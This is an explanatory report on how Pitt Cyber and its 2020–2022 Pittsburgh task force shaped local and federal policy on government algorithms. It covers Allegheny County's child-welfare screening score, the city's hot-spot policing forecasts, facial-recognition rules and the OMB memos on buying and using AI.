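# Pitt Cyber's influence on government use of AI and algorithmic accountability

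## Pitt Cyber, the region's algorithms and the task force of 2020

The University of Pittsburgh Institute for Cyber Law, Policy, and Security, known as Pitt Cyber, works on the law and policy of networks, data and algorithms. Since 2020 it has tried to shape how governments choose, buy and disclose the software that helps them make decisions about people. It started in Pittsburgh and surrounding Allegheny County, where officials already used such software to screen reports of child maltreatment, advise judges on bail and direct police patrols. It later turned to the federal government.

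David Hickton founded the institute in 2017, after six years as US attorney (the chief federal prosecutor) for western Pennsylvania. His University of Pittsburgh staff profile, *David Hickton*, still listed him as director in May 2026. Beth Schwanke, a lawyer with a background in legislative outreach and policy research, became executive director in the institute's early years, according to *Cyber Institute Continues Steady Growth* in Pittwire, the university's news service. Pittwire's *Pitt Cyber announced 2 new staff members* reported that Jessica Kuntz, a former State Department officer, later joined as policy director and Yu-Ru Lin, a computing professor at the university, as research and academic director. Two local foundations, the Heinz Endowments and the Hillman Foundation, supported the work on local algorithms.

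Accounts of influence tend to confuse four things that can happen to a recommendation. Being heard means that officials received it, by sitting in the meeting or reading the letter. Being answered means that someone with authority replied to its substance. Adoption means that a government did what the recommendation asked, which can easily happen even if nobody there has read it. Attribution needs evidence that the government acted because of the recommendation, such as an official's own account or borrowed wording. At the very least, the recommendation must have come before the act.

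### The child-welfare score

Christopher Deluzio, then Pitt Cyber's policy director, told Route Fifty (2020), a news site for state and local officials, that the institute chose the subject partly because the county "has been a leader in doing things with algorithms." The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which the county's Department of Human Services has used since August 2016.

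The tool helps call screeners decide how to handle phone reports that a child may be suffering neglect or another kind of maltreatment. A screener can "screen in" a report, which opens an investigation, or screen it out and perhaps offer the family other help. Callers often know little. Before 2016, the screener searched the county's records by hand and made a judgment. Now the tool gathers hundreds of data elements on each person named in the report from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioral-health and birth records, and estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from the home within two years. The screener sees this estimate as a score from 1 to 20, according to StateScoop's *Pitt think tank to review ethics of algorithms in local governments*. At the highest scores, the county must investigate. Below that threshold, the screener weighs the score with all the other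 information and decides. Only the screener and a supervisor see the score, not investigators or judges.

The tool predicts removal from the home, which is not the same as abuse. The county chose removal because a judge orders it, with lawyers for all the parties present, so it is reasonably independent of the child-welfare agency whose calls the tool sorts.

The county justified the tool by arguing that the old process sorted reports badly. According to its own analysis, screeners had turned away 27% of the highest-risk cases and sent investigators out on 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Those figures depend on a way of ranking cases by risk, so they are most persuasive to people who already trust the ranking.

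The county also sought outside opinion, which impressed the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms. Pitt Cyber set up this body in 2020, and the task force's 2022 report gives the fullest account of both systems described here. The county held six meetings on the project and invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to the three that were open. It commissioned an ethical analysis and published a reply. Hornby Zeller Associates evaluated the process, and Stanford University evaluated the effects. Stanford found that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case, and that screeners identified more children who needed further help. But it found no fall in how often children whom screeners had turned away were reported again, a rate one would hope better screening would reduce. A separate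 comparison with hospital records found that children with high scores also had more visits for injuries, including injuries from abuse.

These were early results, and some came from people close to the tool. Its lead developer, Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, was an author of the hospital study. Critics had objected from the start that the tool could expose poor households to more government scrutiny. Much of the county's data comes from publicly funded services, and the county wanted to add records from private insurers to make the data more representative. Sharper criticism of the AFST came after 2020.

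### The hot-spot forecasts

The city's system attracted much less attention. In 2017 the Pittsburgh Bureau of Police and the city's technology department began an experiment in predictive policing with Metro21, a smart-cities institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers used police records of 206,150 crime incidents from 2011 to 2016, along with about a million 911 calls. They labeled the places with the most serious crime over several years "chronic" hot spots. A neural network identified "temporary" hot spots, where it forecast a spike in crime in the coming week. Each police zone received three of each kind to patrol.

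The researchers found that serious violent crime fell by 25.3% per hot spot relative to the control hot spots. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project* reports a 34% drop in temporary hot spots and a 24% drop in chronic ones. It also reports four arrests in 20,000 patrols and no sign that crime had moved elsewhere. The drop in temporary hot spots is the relevant result for the AI, because simple counts of past crimes were enough to find the chronic ones.

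Hickton worried about a feedback loop. In an interview with Davis, in *New task force to address bias*, he said the city would send officers wherever the old numbers were high and so "reinforce those numbers," while neighborhoods that police had ignored would stay ignored. The model's design partly addressed this objection. The model used no demographic data, and the police told the task force that it left out arrests, traffic stops and other actions that officers initiate themselves, which are the records most likely to grow when more officers are present. But it also left out crimes that nobody reports, and deciding which neighborhoods get extra patrols remains sensitive whatever data the model uses.

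Nobody outside the project could settle the matter. The task force knew of no external review and found no attempt by the city to inform or consult residents about the system before patrols began. In March 2021 the researchers could share their experimental data but still lacked police permission to release the historical data behind the forecasts. Some task force members found the crime results compelling and others distrusted the data, but they agreed that the secrecy alone justified suspending the program.

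### The task force and its New York predecessor

Pitt Cyber (2020) announced the task force on 22 January 2020. Hickton chaired it, and the Heinz Endowments funded it. It had 22 members at launch, and the final report lists 21. The members included professors of law, statistics, computing and social work, the president of the Urban League of Greater Pittsburgh, a pediatrician who studies child abuse, a lawyer from the ACLU of Pennsylvania and three Pitt Cyber leaders: Hickton, Schwanke and Deluzio. The task force studied what it came to call public algorithmic systems, meaning any computations that aid or replace government decisions affecting people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety.

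The task force also had a government advisory panel. The final list named seven members, all from city and county offices, who did not sign the report. They included Heath Johnson, who managed crime analysis for the police, and Erin Dalton, who had led the county's work on the AFST. Dalton told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, in *Pitt task force will examine algorithms used in local government*, that the group could lay out protocols for agencies to follow or suggest a way for citizens to complain. By the measure above, the panel made it almost automatic that the task force would be heard, because officials who ran the systems took part from the beginning. But the panel did not commit them to anything. Hickton acknowledged this, telling Smart Cities Dive that "those who have decision-making responsibility can make the decisions."

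This closeness also meant that the task force was a friendly reviewer where the county was concerned. One member, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, had studied the AFST with its developers, and another had sat on the committee that chose those developers. Hickton called the county's leadership in the area "outstanding" in the week of the launch, before the task force had examined anything. The task force did disclose both members' ties in its report, and it looked at how agencies adopted systems rather than setting out to audit a particular one.

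New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force was the example to avoid. The city council voted to create it in 2017, and it reported in November 2019. Members quarreled over what counted as an algorithm, and the group took nearly a year to hold a public meeting. Critics, including some members, complained that the process was opaque and sidelined dissent. Its main product was a new post, an officer for algorithm policy, which the city had still not filled when Pittsburgh's task force began. Pitt Cyber designed its task force differently. A university ran it and foundations funded it, so no mayor controlled its agenda or its text, and it scheduled public meetings within two months. But it lacked the official standing of New York's group, which the city had created, and nobody in Pittsburgh's government was obliged to respond to Pitt Cyber.

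The task force planned four public meetings but held only two in person before the pandemic forced it to move online. Both were in the Homewood neighborhood, and they drew 47 participants in all. Government Technology reported that at one of them, in March 2020, residents discussed the AFST, the police forecasts and the algorithms that courts use in bail decisions. Some suggested keeping the hot-spot map but having the city send help with housing, poverty and joblessness instead of patrols.

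### The exchange with Mayor Peduto

On 16 June 2020 the task force wrote to Mayor Bill Peduto about the police program. It objected that no city website had any information about the forecasts and that the city had not consulted the public, and it argued that the program should stay suspended. Peduto's reply is also dated 16 June, but the task force says that date is an error and that he sent it on 20 June. He wrote that he and the city's public safety leaders shared the concern that predictive policing could "exacerbate implicit bias and racial inequities." PublicSource, a nonprofit Pittsburgh newsroom, later reported that he thanked the group for its warning and noted that the city had suspended the program indefinitely. The Post-Gazette reported the suspension on 23 June, according to the list of press coverage in Pitt Cyber's *In the News*.

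This order of events makes the outcome look like a clear success, and some later accounts treat it as one. RIIPL, an information-policy institute at Rutgers University, states that the task force advised the city against adopting the system and that the city "did not implement it." Ellen Goodman, a professor at the institute, sat on the task force. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) dates the suspension to June 2020.

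The dates do not support this. Police had been patrolling the hot spots citywide before the program stopped. Carnegie Mellon's project ended in December 2019, when its funding ran out, and the university stopped sharing data with the police. Route Fifty also reported a pause since that month. So the program had stopped about six months before the letter, and before Pitt Cyber announced the task force. The pause seems not to have been widely known, since Pitt Cyber's launch release in January still listed police deployment among the county's current uses of algorithms. The main text of the task force report says the group urged the city to suspend the program, while an endnote says, more accurately, that the group asked for it to *remain* suspended.

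Pitt Cyber therefore cannot take credit for stopping the forecasts. The mayor himself responded to the substance of its letter within four days, and the city kept the program off, as the letter asked. It is harder to say whether the city did so because of the letter. George Floyd's murder on 25 May had set off protests in Pittsburgh, and a petition to Carnegie Mellon's leadership, *Confronting Racial Prejudice at Carnegie Mellon University*, listed the policing project among the university's harms to Black communities. A restart would also have needed new money and a partner willing to share data again. Most plausibly, the letter had the smaller effect of getting the mayor to make a public commitment after the research project had already ended quietly.

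Peduto's reply may also reflect the March meeting. He wrote that hot spots might benefit from a social worker or an outreach team, "not traditional policing," and pointed to a new city Office of Community Health and Safety. Residents had proposed something similar in Homewood, but the idea was also common in the summer of 2020. The mayor's office did not respond when Route Fifty asked whether the city had made any progress on it.

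### The facial-recognition law

Peduto had said only that the city had no plans to restart the program "at this time," and Councilman Corey O'Connor wanted a firmer commitment. He told Pittsburgh City Paper (2020) that he wanted to make public safety officials come to the council first if they wanted the technology back. His bill, introduced on 25 August 2020, covered both facial recognition and predictive policing. The draft, Pittsburgh City Council's *Ordinance amending and supplementing the Pittsburgh Code of Ordinances* (2020), defined predictive policing broadly enough to include forecasts of where crime would occur, so the bill would have covered the Carnegie Mellon system. The council could approve a tool only if it found that the tool did not perpetuate bias, posed no risk to civil rights and was consistent with peer-reviewed research.

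The council passed an amended version on 22 September, with eight votes in favor and one abstention. It let the public safety director skip council approval for up to 90 days in an emergency, PublicSource reported. The larger gap was that the law does not apply to JNET, the Pennsylvania Justice Network, a state system that lets police run facial recognition on driver's license and prison photos. Pittsburgh police had used JNET that June to identify a suspect from a Black Lives Matter protest, despite a written policy that the bureau did not use facial recognition. O'Connor doubted that a city could legally forbid a state-run tool. Councilman Ricky Burgess voted for the measure but called it "a Pinocchio bill" because it did not cover the one system that officers were using.

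There is little sign that Pitt Cyber was involved in the facial recognition bill. O'Connor revised it with Councilwoman Erika Strassburger, the city's law department and Peduto's chief of staff (Davidson, 2020, *Mayor Peduto to sign legislation restricting facial recognition in Pittsburgh*). The researchers who addressed the council on 2 September studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh and wanted an outright ban (Davidson, 2020, *Pittsburgh City Council told facial recognition bill should be stronger*). The Black Political Empowerment Project, a local civil rights group, separately criticized the technology (KDKA, *City Council Discusses Facial Recognition Technology And Policing*). O'Connor cited other cities as examples, including San Francisco and Oakland. Pitt Cyber's long list of the task force's op-eds, press coverage and events does not include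 the law.

An indirect link is conceivable, since the task force's letter helped make the forecasts a public issue two months before O'Connor introduced his bill, but no official mentioned such a link in coverage of the vote. The task force's 2022 report included advice to avoid facial recognition among its seven recommendations, but it came a year and a half after the council acted.

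## The 2022 report and what the city and county did with it

The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms published its report in March 2022, with seven nonbinding recommendations for governments in the Pittsburgh region. The task force said its advice might fall short, and that the public might then support "more robust and mandatory regulation."

The task force's members had not audited any systems, so the report contains no findings of their own on whether the AFST, the courts' bail scores or the police forecasts were accurate or fair. That limit became important because the task force held up the county human services department as an example to other agencies, and the department's best-known tool soon came under much closer scrutiny.

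### What the task force recommended

The task force adapted its definition of a public algorithmic system from the law professor Rashida Richardson. The definition covers whole systems and processes, not only the algorithms inside them. What happens to a resident also depends on the rules and people around an algorithm. With the AFST, for example, the county's rule for handling the highest scores matters as much as how those scores are calculated.

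Taken literally, this definition could cover a lot of harmless office software, so the task force scaled scrutiny to risk. It borrowed a framework from Gretchen Greene, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who also commented on a draft of the report. An agency using it asks whether a system uses residents' data and whether they can opt out. It also asks whether the system relies on a legally protected trait or a proxy for one, how bad the worst outcome could be, and how hard it would be to challenge a result. A phone app that detects potholes is rated low risk, software that schedules restaurant inspections is in the middle, and sentencing scores, predictive policing and child protection are high risk. The weakness is that the agency that wants the system also rates its risk. The task force encouraged agencies to consult the public on the rating but named nobody who could overrule the agency.

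Public participation would depend on that rating. For the lowest-risk systems, publishing the basic facts and inviting comments would usually be enough. For riskier ones, the task force thought a comment period was not enough and wanted agencies to seek out the people most likely to be affected, before and after a system went live.

The task force also wanted agencies to give early notice when they planned to build, buy or deploy a system. The notice would describe the system's purpose and data, the process it would replace, its likely harms and any private funders, so that residents could help decide whether to have the system at all. Consultation can fail when it leaves out important details, as it did in Boston. The school district there asked families about an algorithm for planning bus routes but did not make clear how school start times would change, and the public revolted when it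 found out.

For higher-risk systems, agencies would commission and publish third-party reviews of ethics, process and effects. The text is inconsistent, because it then encourages all three reviews for every system. Residents at the task force's meetings had suggested something stronger, an independent board of experts to review the tools.

The task force's most practical recommendation was that staff check procurement contracts for algorithms before they reach the Pittsburgh City Council, so that members know what they are voting on. Every city procurement contract goes to the council, but only after an agency has chosen a vendor. The task force also urged agencies to buy only systems that outsiders could audit, to keep ownership of government data, and to limit vendors' claims of trade secrecy.

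The task force also recommended that each government run a public registry, with a plain-language entry and a contact for every system. Some task force members were already developing a prototype website. The task force advised governments to avoid facial recognition "for the foreseeable future," partly because even an accurate system could allow invasive surveillance. It also asked for an evaluation one year after the recommendations took effect.

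None of the seven would give an individual family a way to contest a score, although Erin Dalton had raised the idea of a complaints process in 2020. The report says elsewhere that the public must be able to "interrogate and challenge" these systems, but it doesn't set out a procedure for doing so.

### How much residents knew

Much of this advice was based on the assumption that residents did not know which algorithms their governments used. Lin, Schwanke, Farzan and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County*, a joint project of the University of Pittsburgh, Carnegie Mellon and Pitt Cyber. All three named researchers sat on the task force. Between 15 April and 4 May 2021, the team invited 7,982 county residents from a university research registry to take an online survey, and 1,566 completed it. Only 8% said they knew of any algorithm that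 the city or county used to help make decisions, and another 25% were unsure.

More respondents knew of the tools than the 8% figure suggests. When shown a list of local tools, 52% said they had heard of the smart traffic lights and 29% of predictive policing. Only 34% had heard of none of the tools listed. But few had thought of the tools as algorithms or could name one unprompted. This still supports the case for a registry, though perhaps more for one that explains how the tools work than for a bare list.

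Approval depended heavily on what the algorithms were used for. Lin and colleagues found that 71% of respondents agreed that governments should use algorithms in transportation, compared with 37% each for social services and criminal justice. Non-white respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to strongly disagree with their use across the sectors. 73% of respondents were concerned about a lack of transparency and 65% about a lack of public involvement. Both concern figures may be somewhat inflated, because respondents were agreeing or disagreeing with statements that began "I am concerned."

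Registry members are volunteers, and the survey could not reach those without an email address, who tended to be older, Black or less educated. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population, which helps but cannot recover the views of people who were not invited. The survey took place almost a year before the report came out, so it gives a baseline for public awareness. Repeating it could show whether the report or anything that followed changed that awareness.

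### What the city and county did

The table separates practices that existed before the report from those that came later. "Not established" means the evidence does not settle whether a government acted.

| Recommendation | Before March 2022 | City, to December 2026 | County, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public participation | County held open meetings on the AFST | Not established | Not established |
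| Early notice | County discussed the AFST publicly before launch | Not established | Not established |
| Third-party review | County published outside reviews of the AFST | Not established | Published its own summary of research in 2024; new outside review not established |
| Procurement check | City data charter called for "bias-free" use of algorithms | Staff question vendors about their algorithms | Not established |
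| Public registry | Task force members were developing a prototype | Not established; AI policy still unpublished in mid-2026 | Not established; operations manual promised in mid-2026 |
| Avoid facial recognition | City law of 2020, with an exception for the state's JNET system | Further limits not established | Not established |
| Evaluation after a year | Not applicable | Not established | Not established |

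The best evidence of influence comes from the city. In the summer of 2024, Heidi Norman, then the city's performance and innovation director, told PublicSource that the city had found the task force's recommendations helpful. She said its internal policy on algorithms focused on asking suppliers what their products do and how they work. Some departments used software that recommended job applicants, and Norman wanted to know what biases it might contain. Questioning suppliers is close to what the task force recommended for procurement, but it is unclear whether the city does this before a contract reaches the council, as the task force wanted.

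Chris Belasco, who managed the city's data services, sat on the task force's government advisory panel. He later became chief data officer and helped write the city's AI guidelines. The city had also joined the Government AI Coalition, a group of more than 250 public agencies started by San Jose, California, so he and Norman had its template policy to adapt as well. Norman's remark is good evidence that the city read the report and thought well of it, but weaker evidence that the report changed what the city did, since she did not tie any particular rule to the task force.

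The city wrote its rules on generative AI for a more immediate reason. Employees began using ChatGPT on the city's network in 2023, and officials had to either block it or regulate it. They drafted a policy that October and revised it in February 2024. According to Rich Lord, PublicSource's managing editor, it barred staff from entering private city data into chatbots and from using generative AI in anything that affected residents' rights or safety. Staff also had to log each use and disclose it to whoever received the result. The ban on uses affecting rights or safety resembles the task force's concern with high-risk systems, but the task force wrote its report before these tools became popular and made no specific recommendations about them.

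Lord could describe the policy only because the newsroom had filed a public records request after the city declined to hand it over. The city revised the policy in 2025 to make Microsoft's Copilot Chat the recommended tool, but in mid-2026 it still had not published the new version. Its press secretary said the focus had been on "familiarizing city staff with the guidelines." Pittsburgh's public safety department did not answer PublicSource's questions about which algorithmic tools the police used or whether a formal policy governed them. The city thus followed the task force's advice on managing vendors but withheld the information that would let residents check on officials, even though secrecy had been the task force's main complaint about the police forecasts.

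The county moved more slowly on generative AI. In 2024 it blocked the programs on its computers while a working group drafted a policy, and it planned to write guidelines for other kinds of AI afterward. By July 2026 it had an AI policy and was preparing an operations manual for staff, which County Manager John Fournier expected to publish "within the next few months." It is unclear whether he had done so by December.

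By then, Pitt Cyber's executive director, Beth Schwanke, was advising the county, PublicSource reported. She described transparency as publishing the ways a government uses AI, or having a registry where residents could see how it affects them. She was still describing a registry as something for officials to take up four years after the report, which suggests that the county did not yet have a full one. It is unclear whether the task force members finished their prototype, whether anyone carried out the one-year evaluation, or whether Pitt Cyber has formally testified to the city or county council since 2022. Schwanke's advisory role shows that county officials wanted the institute's help, but determining what difference she made would require comparing the policy's text with her advice.

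County council members introduced an AI bill in September 2026, but it concerns political advertising rather than the government's own systems. It would require disclaimers on campaign material made with AI, according to WPXI's *Allegheny County council members introducing legislation calling for disclaimer* (2026).

The report was also addressed to the region's smaller governments, and Allegheny County has 129 municipalities besides Pittsburgh. In May and June 2026, Pitt Cyber surveyed local officials across Pennsylvania through the Local Government Academy, a nonprofit that trains them. Of the respondents, 81% had no policy on generative AI, and 62% of those without one thought it would be valuable. Most served small municipalities outside the city. Schwanke said some were telling employees not to use AI at all, which she considered "probably counterproductive." Belasco and a city colleague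 had meanwhile given a webinar for the academy on responsible use. This is a plausible route for the task force's ideas to reach the suburbs, although the webinar started from the city's own guidelines.

### The praise for the county, tested

The task force was impressed by the human services department's efforts to develop the AFST openly, and it told other agencies to follow the department's example on outside reviews. Later scrutiny mostly concerned matters the task force had chosen not to examine, such as which data the tool used and how the scores affected particular families.

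WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), an Associated Press story, reported that federal civil rights lawyers were examining whether the AFST might discriminate against people with disabilities. Two anonymous sources said the lawyers had urged them to file formal complaints. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, had filed one in October 2022 for a client with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The AP found that the tool had at times used data on diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that many disabled people receive. An earlier AP investigation had identified other variables that could act as proxies for race.

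The county replied that it included such data because the data helped predict removals, and that "it should come as no surprise" if parents with disabilities needed more support. It had revised the tool several times and sometimes taken disability data out. Traci LaLiberte, a child-welfare researcher at the University of Minnesota, objected that these variables measure traits people cannot change, rather than how they treat their children. Both points can be true. A diagnosis may predict removal because child-welfare agencies and courts have treated disabled parents more harshly, in which case a more accurate prediction would perpetuate that treatment.

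The county also said it was "not aware of any concerns" about the disability variables from past evaluations or community feedback. If so, a question that reporters and lawyers later thought serious had not come up in the outside reviews and public meetings that the task force admired. The usefulness of third-party review depends on the questions reviewers ask, and here the agency had commissioned the reviews.

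The ACLU published a critical analysis of the AFST in 2023 with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights cases. They argued that such tools rest on arbitrary design decisions, "give families no opportunity for recourse" and "perpetuate racial bias," as quoted by PublicSource. The complaint about recourse matches the gap in the task force's own recommendations.

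The county can answer concerns about race with evidence that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gathered in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. One study compared the gap between Black and white children before and after the AFST began. To account for other changes over the same period, it used reports that the tool does not score. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap in how often screeners opened an investigation fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among children whose cases screeners had sent for investigation, the gap in removals from the home fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. A second study of the county also found smaller gaps. Its lead researcher, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford, had carried out the county's earlier evaluation. In a randomized trial in Larimer County, Colorado, a similar tool cut the gap in investigations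 by half.

These studies are considerably stronger evidence than the task force had in 2022, and they count against the claim that the AFST made racial disparities worse than they were when screeners worked without it. They do not settle whether the score is fair. Comparing Black and white children in the same risk band assumes that the same score means the same danger for both, which critics of the data dispute. The studies also compared only racial groups, so they do not address the disability complaint.

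The county's review also shows that, despite its openness, some of the staff who used the tool knew little about how it worked. The department had published a full list of the AFST's variables years earlier. Yet when researchers interviewed call screeners for a 2022 study, the screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly altered information to try to work out its logic, and some felt pressure to follow its recommendations. An earlier study, however, found evidence that screeners exercised independent judgment. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, their decisions followed the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong ones they were shown.

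In another study, 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and nonprofit administrators discussed predictive tools in child welfare and reacted mostly negatively. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that their concerns "did not appear justified," noting that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps. That is a fair reply to a claim that the AFST widens those gaps. But participants had also asked for affected families to have more say in how agencies use such tools. Evidence on racial gaps cannot show that this request is mistaken, and the task force had recommended something close to it.

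The rules for using the score have also changed. By 2024, the default was to investigate if the score was 18 to 20 and the household had a child under 16, and not to investigate if the score was 12 or below and every child was at least seven. In both cases the screener saw a "high-risk" or "low-risk" label instead of a number. Supervisors could override the default and regularly did. The county attributed changes in these policies to its leadership, its frontline staff and its own data analysis. It did not mention the public, whom the task force wanted agencies to involve in any substantive change. However, the county did not say when these rules changed, so the change may have come before the report.

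The AFST was still in use in late 2026, and it remains unclear what came of the Justice Department's interest. On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County dates the tool's process and impact evaluations to 2018 and 2019. It says the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years," but the model predicts removal from the home, according to the county's own research summary.

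## Federal comments and research on how cities buy AI, 2023 to 2026

Pitt Cyber ended the task force in 2023. That year it shared a toolkit for residents and the prototype registry that task force members had been developing, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2023). It also began sending advice to the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which was drafting new rules for how federal agencies use AI.

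OMB sets such rules in memos to the heads of agencies. On 1 November 2023 it published a draft memo and invited comments until 5 December. Anyone could file one on Regulations.gov. OMB can turn down a request no matter how many people make it, and a comment is most useful when it gives officials a fact or wording they lacked. Publishing a draft makes influence easier to trace, because people can compare the draft with the final version.

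### The comment of December 2023

Pitt Cyber filed its comment under Hickton's name. According to its own summary, Pitt Cyber made recommendations about chief AI officers, who would oversee each agency's use of AI, and about automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer even when it is wrong.

OMB received 208 submissions. Its response, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), sorts the comments by subject and names none of the commenters. Some copies appear to give the total as 2,082 because a footnote mark runs into the number.

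Several commenters had written about chief AI officers. OMB declined to set detailed qualifications for the job, but it limited the officers' power to exempt particular uses of AI from the safeguards. An officer would have to certify every year that each exemption was still valid and publish a summary of the reasons. OMB made that change in response to commenters who thought the officers had too much discretion, and it is unclear whether Pitt Cyber was one of them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, also commented on the officers' duties and welcomed much of the draft (CDT 2023). OMB does not discuss automation bias in its response.

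OMB's final memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is usually called M-24-10. According to a footnote, it accounts for the public comments, including Pitt Cyber's and 207 others. No evidence ties a particular change to Pitt Cyber.

OMB addressed some of the task force's earlier concerns. It added police use of biometric identification to the list of uses that agencies must presume affect people's rights, and it advised agencies to check the accuracy of these systems before buying them. It refused to prohibit predictive policing. It also refused to extend the safeguards to state and local governments that run federally funded programs, so M-24-10 did not cover tools like the AFST.

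### How governments buy AI without noticing

OMB put no required contract terms in M-24-10 and promised to deal with procurement separately. It began that work with its *Request for Information*, published on 29 March 2024. Because a request for information comes before any draft, commenters have a better chance to shape what officials write first, but nobody can later compare a draft with the final text to see what the comments changed.

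Pitt Cyber answered on 26 April, this time jointly with Carnegie Mellon University's Responsible AI Initiative. Carnegie Mellon and Pitt Cyber (2024) based their advice on interviews with 17 employees in six cities, with populations from under 50,000 to more than a million. Three of the team's eight members, Schwanke, Kuntz and the postdoctoral researcher Elise Silva, worked for Pitt Cyber.

Their main finding was that governments often don't know when they are buying AI. Sometimes a vendor adds it to software that a city already uses. One interviewee described thousands of applications under existing contracts, all receiving updates, with no standard term requiring vendors to mention new AI features. The employees who oversaw AI might learn of a new feature only when a colleague noticed it on the screen.

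Cities can also acquire AI as part of a service. One city hired a company to grade its streets to help it decide where to spend bond money on construction. A council member noticed that the grades favored some of the wealthiest districts, and the city then discovered that a proprietary AI model had produced the grades. Nobody had checked for AI because, as an employee explained, it was "just a professional service contract for street indexing."

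The team made four recommendations for contracts:

- Vendors should notify an agency when they add AI features to something it has already bought, and the agency's chief AI officer should then review the purchase.
- Where appropriate, the agency should be able to turn off those features without losing any of the original product's functions.
- Procurement staff should ask whether a vendor will use AI to do the work, even when the agency is not buying any technology.
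- Agencies should add these terms to older contracts at renewal.

The team based the second recommendation on a passage in OMB's M-24-10 that let members of the public ask for a human to handle a decision in place of AI, where practicable. The team adapted the idea to protect an agency from its own supplier instead. This is a sensible extension, but it asks for more than OMB had agreed to.

The rest of the comment covered what an agency should do once it knows it is considering AI. The team wanted agencies to assess a project's likely effects before choosing a vendor, as some cities had begun to do. An early assessment can help an agency drop a bad idea before spending much on it, or decide what to demand from bidders. The agency can't answer some questions, such as what data trained the model, until it has a vendor, so it would return to the assessment later.

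Cities also needed to be careful with vendors' own test results. One city with many Vietnamese residents bought a translation tool after the vendor said it had been trained and tested on Vietnamese. The tool performed poorly because residents spoke a dialect missing from the training data.

The team's answer to problems like this was trial purchases. One city paid vendors for prototypes lasting weeks or months, kept them away from city data systems, and made the vendors destroy any data afterward. In one trial a chatbot for residents "started hallucinating," and the city found out before committing to a long contract. San Antonio has since run nearly 30 pilots, and Tech Policy Press' *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* reported that many of the systems were unsuited to city conditions, including classifiers trained on closed campuses in the Midwest. Short trials can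 expose a chatbot's errors within days, but they would reveal much less about a two-year forecast like the AFST's.

The team also asked OMB to limit purchases in which an agency sets a minimum technical standard and takes the cheapest bid that meets it. Under that method, an agency cannot pay more for a vendor that discloses more about its system or does more to protect privacy. The team argued that an agency should do without AI if a system that met the rules cost too much.

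Finally, the team warned that none of this would help if AI came in outside formal procurement, through employees' purchasing cards, donations or research collaborations. Pittsburgh's police forecasts had come through a research collaboration.

### An office program gains an AI feature

The first two recommendations are easiest to judge through an ordinary case. Suppose an agency already pays for a word processor, and the vendor releases an update that adds an assistant for drafting and summarizing text. Nobody has asked for bids or signed anything, so the assistant reaches employees without a reviewer seeing it.

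The notice clause would require the vendor to tell the agency about the assistant, and the agency's chief AI officer would then review it. If the officer had concerns, perhaps about where employees' drafts were going, the agency could use the opt-out clause to switch the assistant off for everyone, and the vendor would have to keep the word processor working as before. But the team proposed adding these clauses to existing contracts only at renewal, so an agency with three years left on its contract would have neither protection until then.

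OMB addressed the problem in M-24-18, its memo on buying AI, which is dated September 2024, though OMB (2024) gave its release date as 3 October. OMB called for vendors to notify agencies of new AI features, much as the team had wanted. However, it excluded common commercial products with AI embedded in them, the kind of software the team had put first. This was quite possibly because of the definition in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, where Congress had written the same exclusion and used a word processor as its example. Agencies could still negotiate a notice clause for these products, but OMB did not instruct them to.

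The notice provision is the closest match between Pitt Cyber's federal advice and federal policy, and the advice came first. That makes influence possible, but OMB had many other sources for contract language. It had asked every commenter about contract terms, and commenters on the earlier memo had already pressed for model clauses. *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, recommended building on standard clauses from Amsterdam and the European Union. The Pittsburgh team also referred OMB to the Government AI Coalition's draft contract language. Without a citation or an official's account, the similarity shows only that OMB and the team agreed on the remedy.

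In April 2025, OMB replaced both Biden-era memos. The month before, ACLU (2025) led a civil society letter urging the Trump administration to keep M-24-10's safeguards and its public inventories of AI uses. BSA (2025), a software industry association, also sent recommendations on both memos that month and asked OMB to keep removing barriers to adoption. OMB's new memo on use, M-25-21, kept the chief AI officers and gave agencies 270 days to write policies on generative AI, according to Gourley's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

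The new memo on buying AI, M-25-22, again excluded common commercial products with embedded AI, so it did not cover the word processor. It was more useful for cases like the street grades, because OMB told agencies to consider requiring bidders to disclose any AI they would use to carry out a contract. In December 2025 OMB issued further requirements for buying large language models, which agencies had until March 2026 to add to their procurement policies. Those requirements mainly concern accuracy and political neutrality, and they do not solve the problem of AI assistants added through software updates.

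### The full study of seven cities

The team kept interviewing until June 2024. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The team revised the paper in May 2025 for a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes each and covered 19 employees, most of them in technology departments, in seven cities. Two researchers coded each transcript separately and then met to settle differences. The team also checked the interviews against the cities' procurement handbooks, contract templates and AI policies where it could get them.

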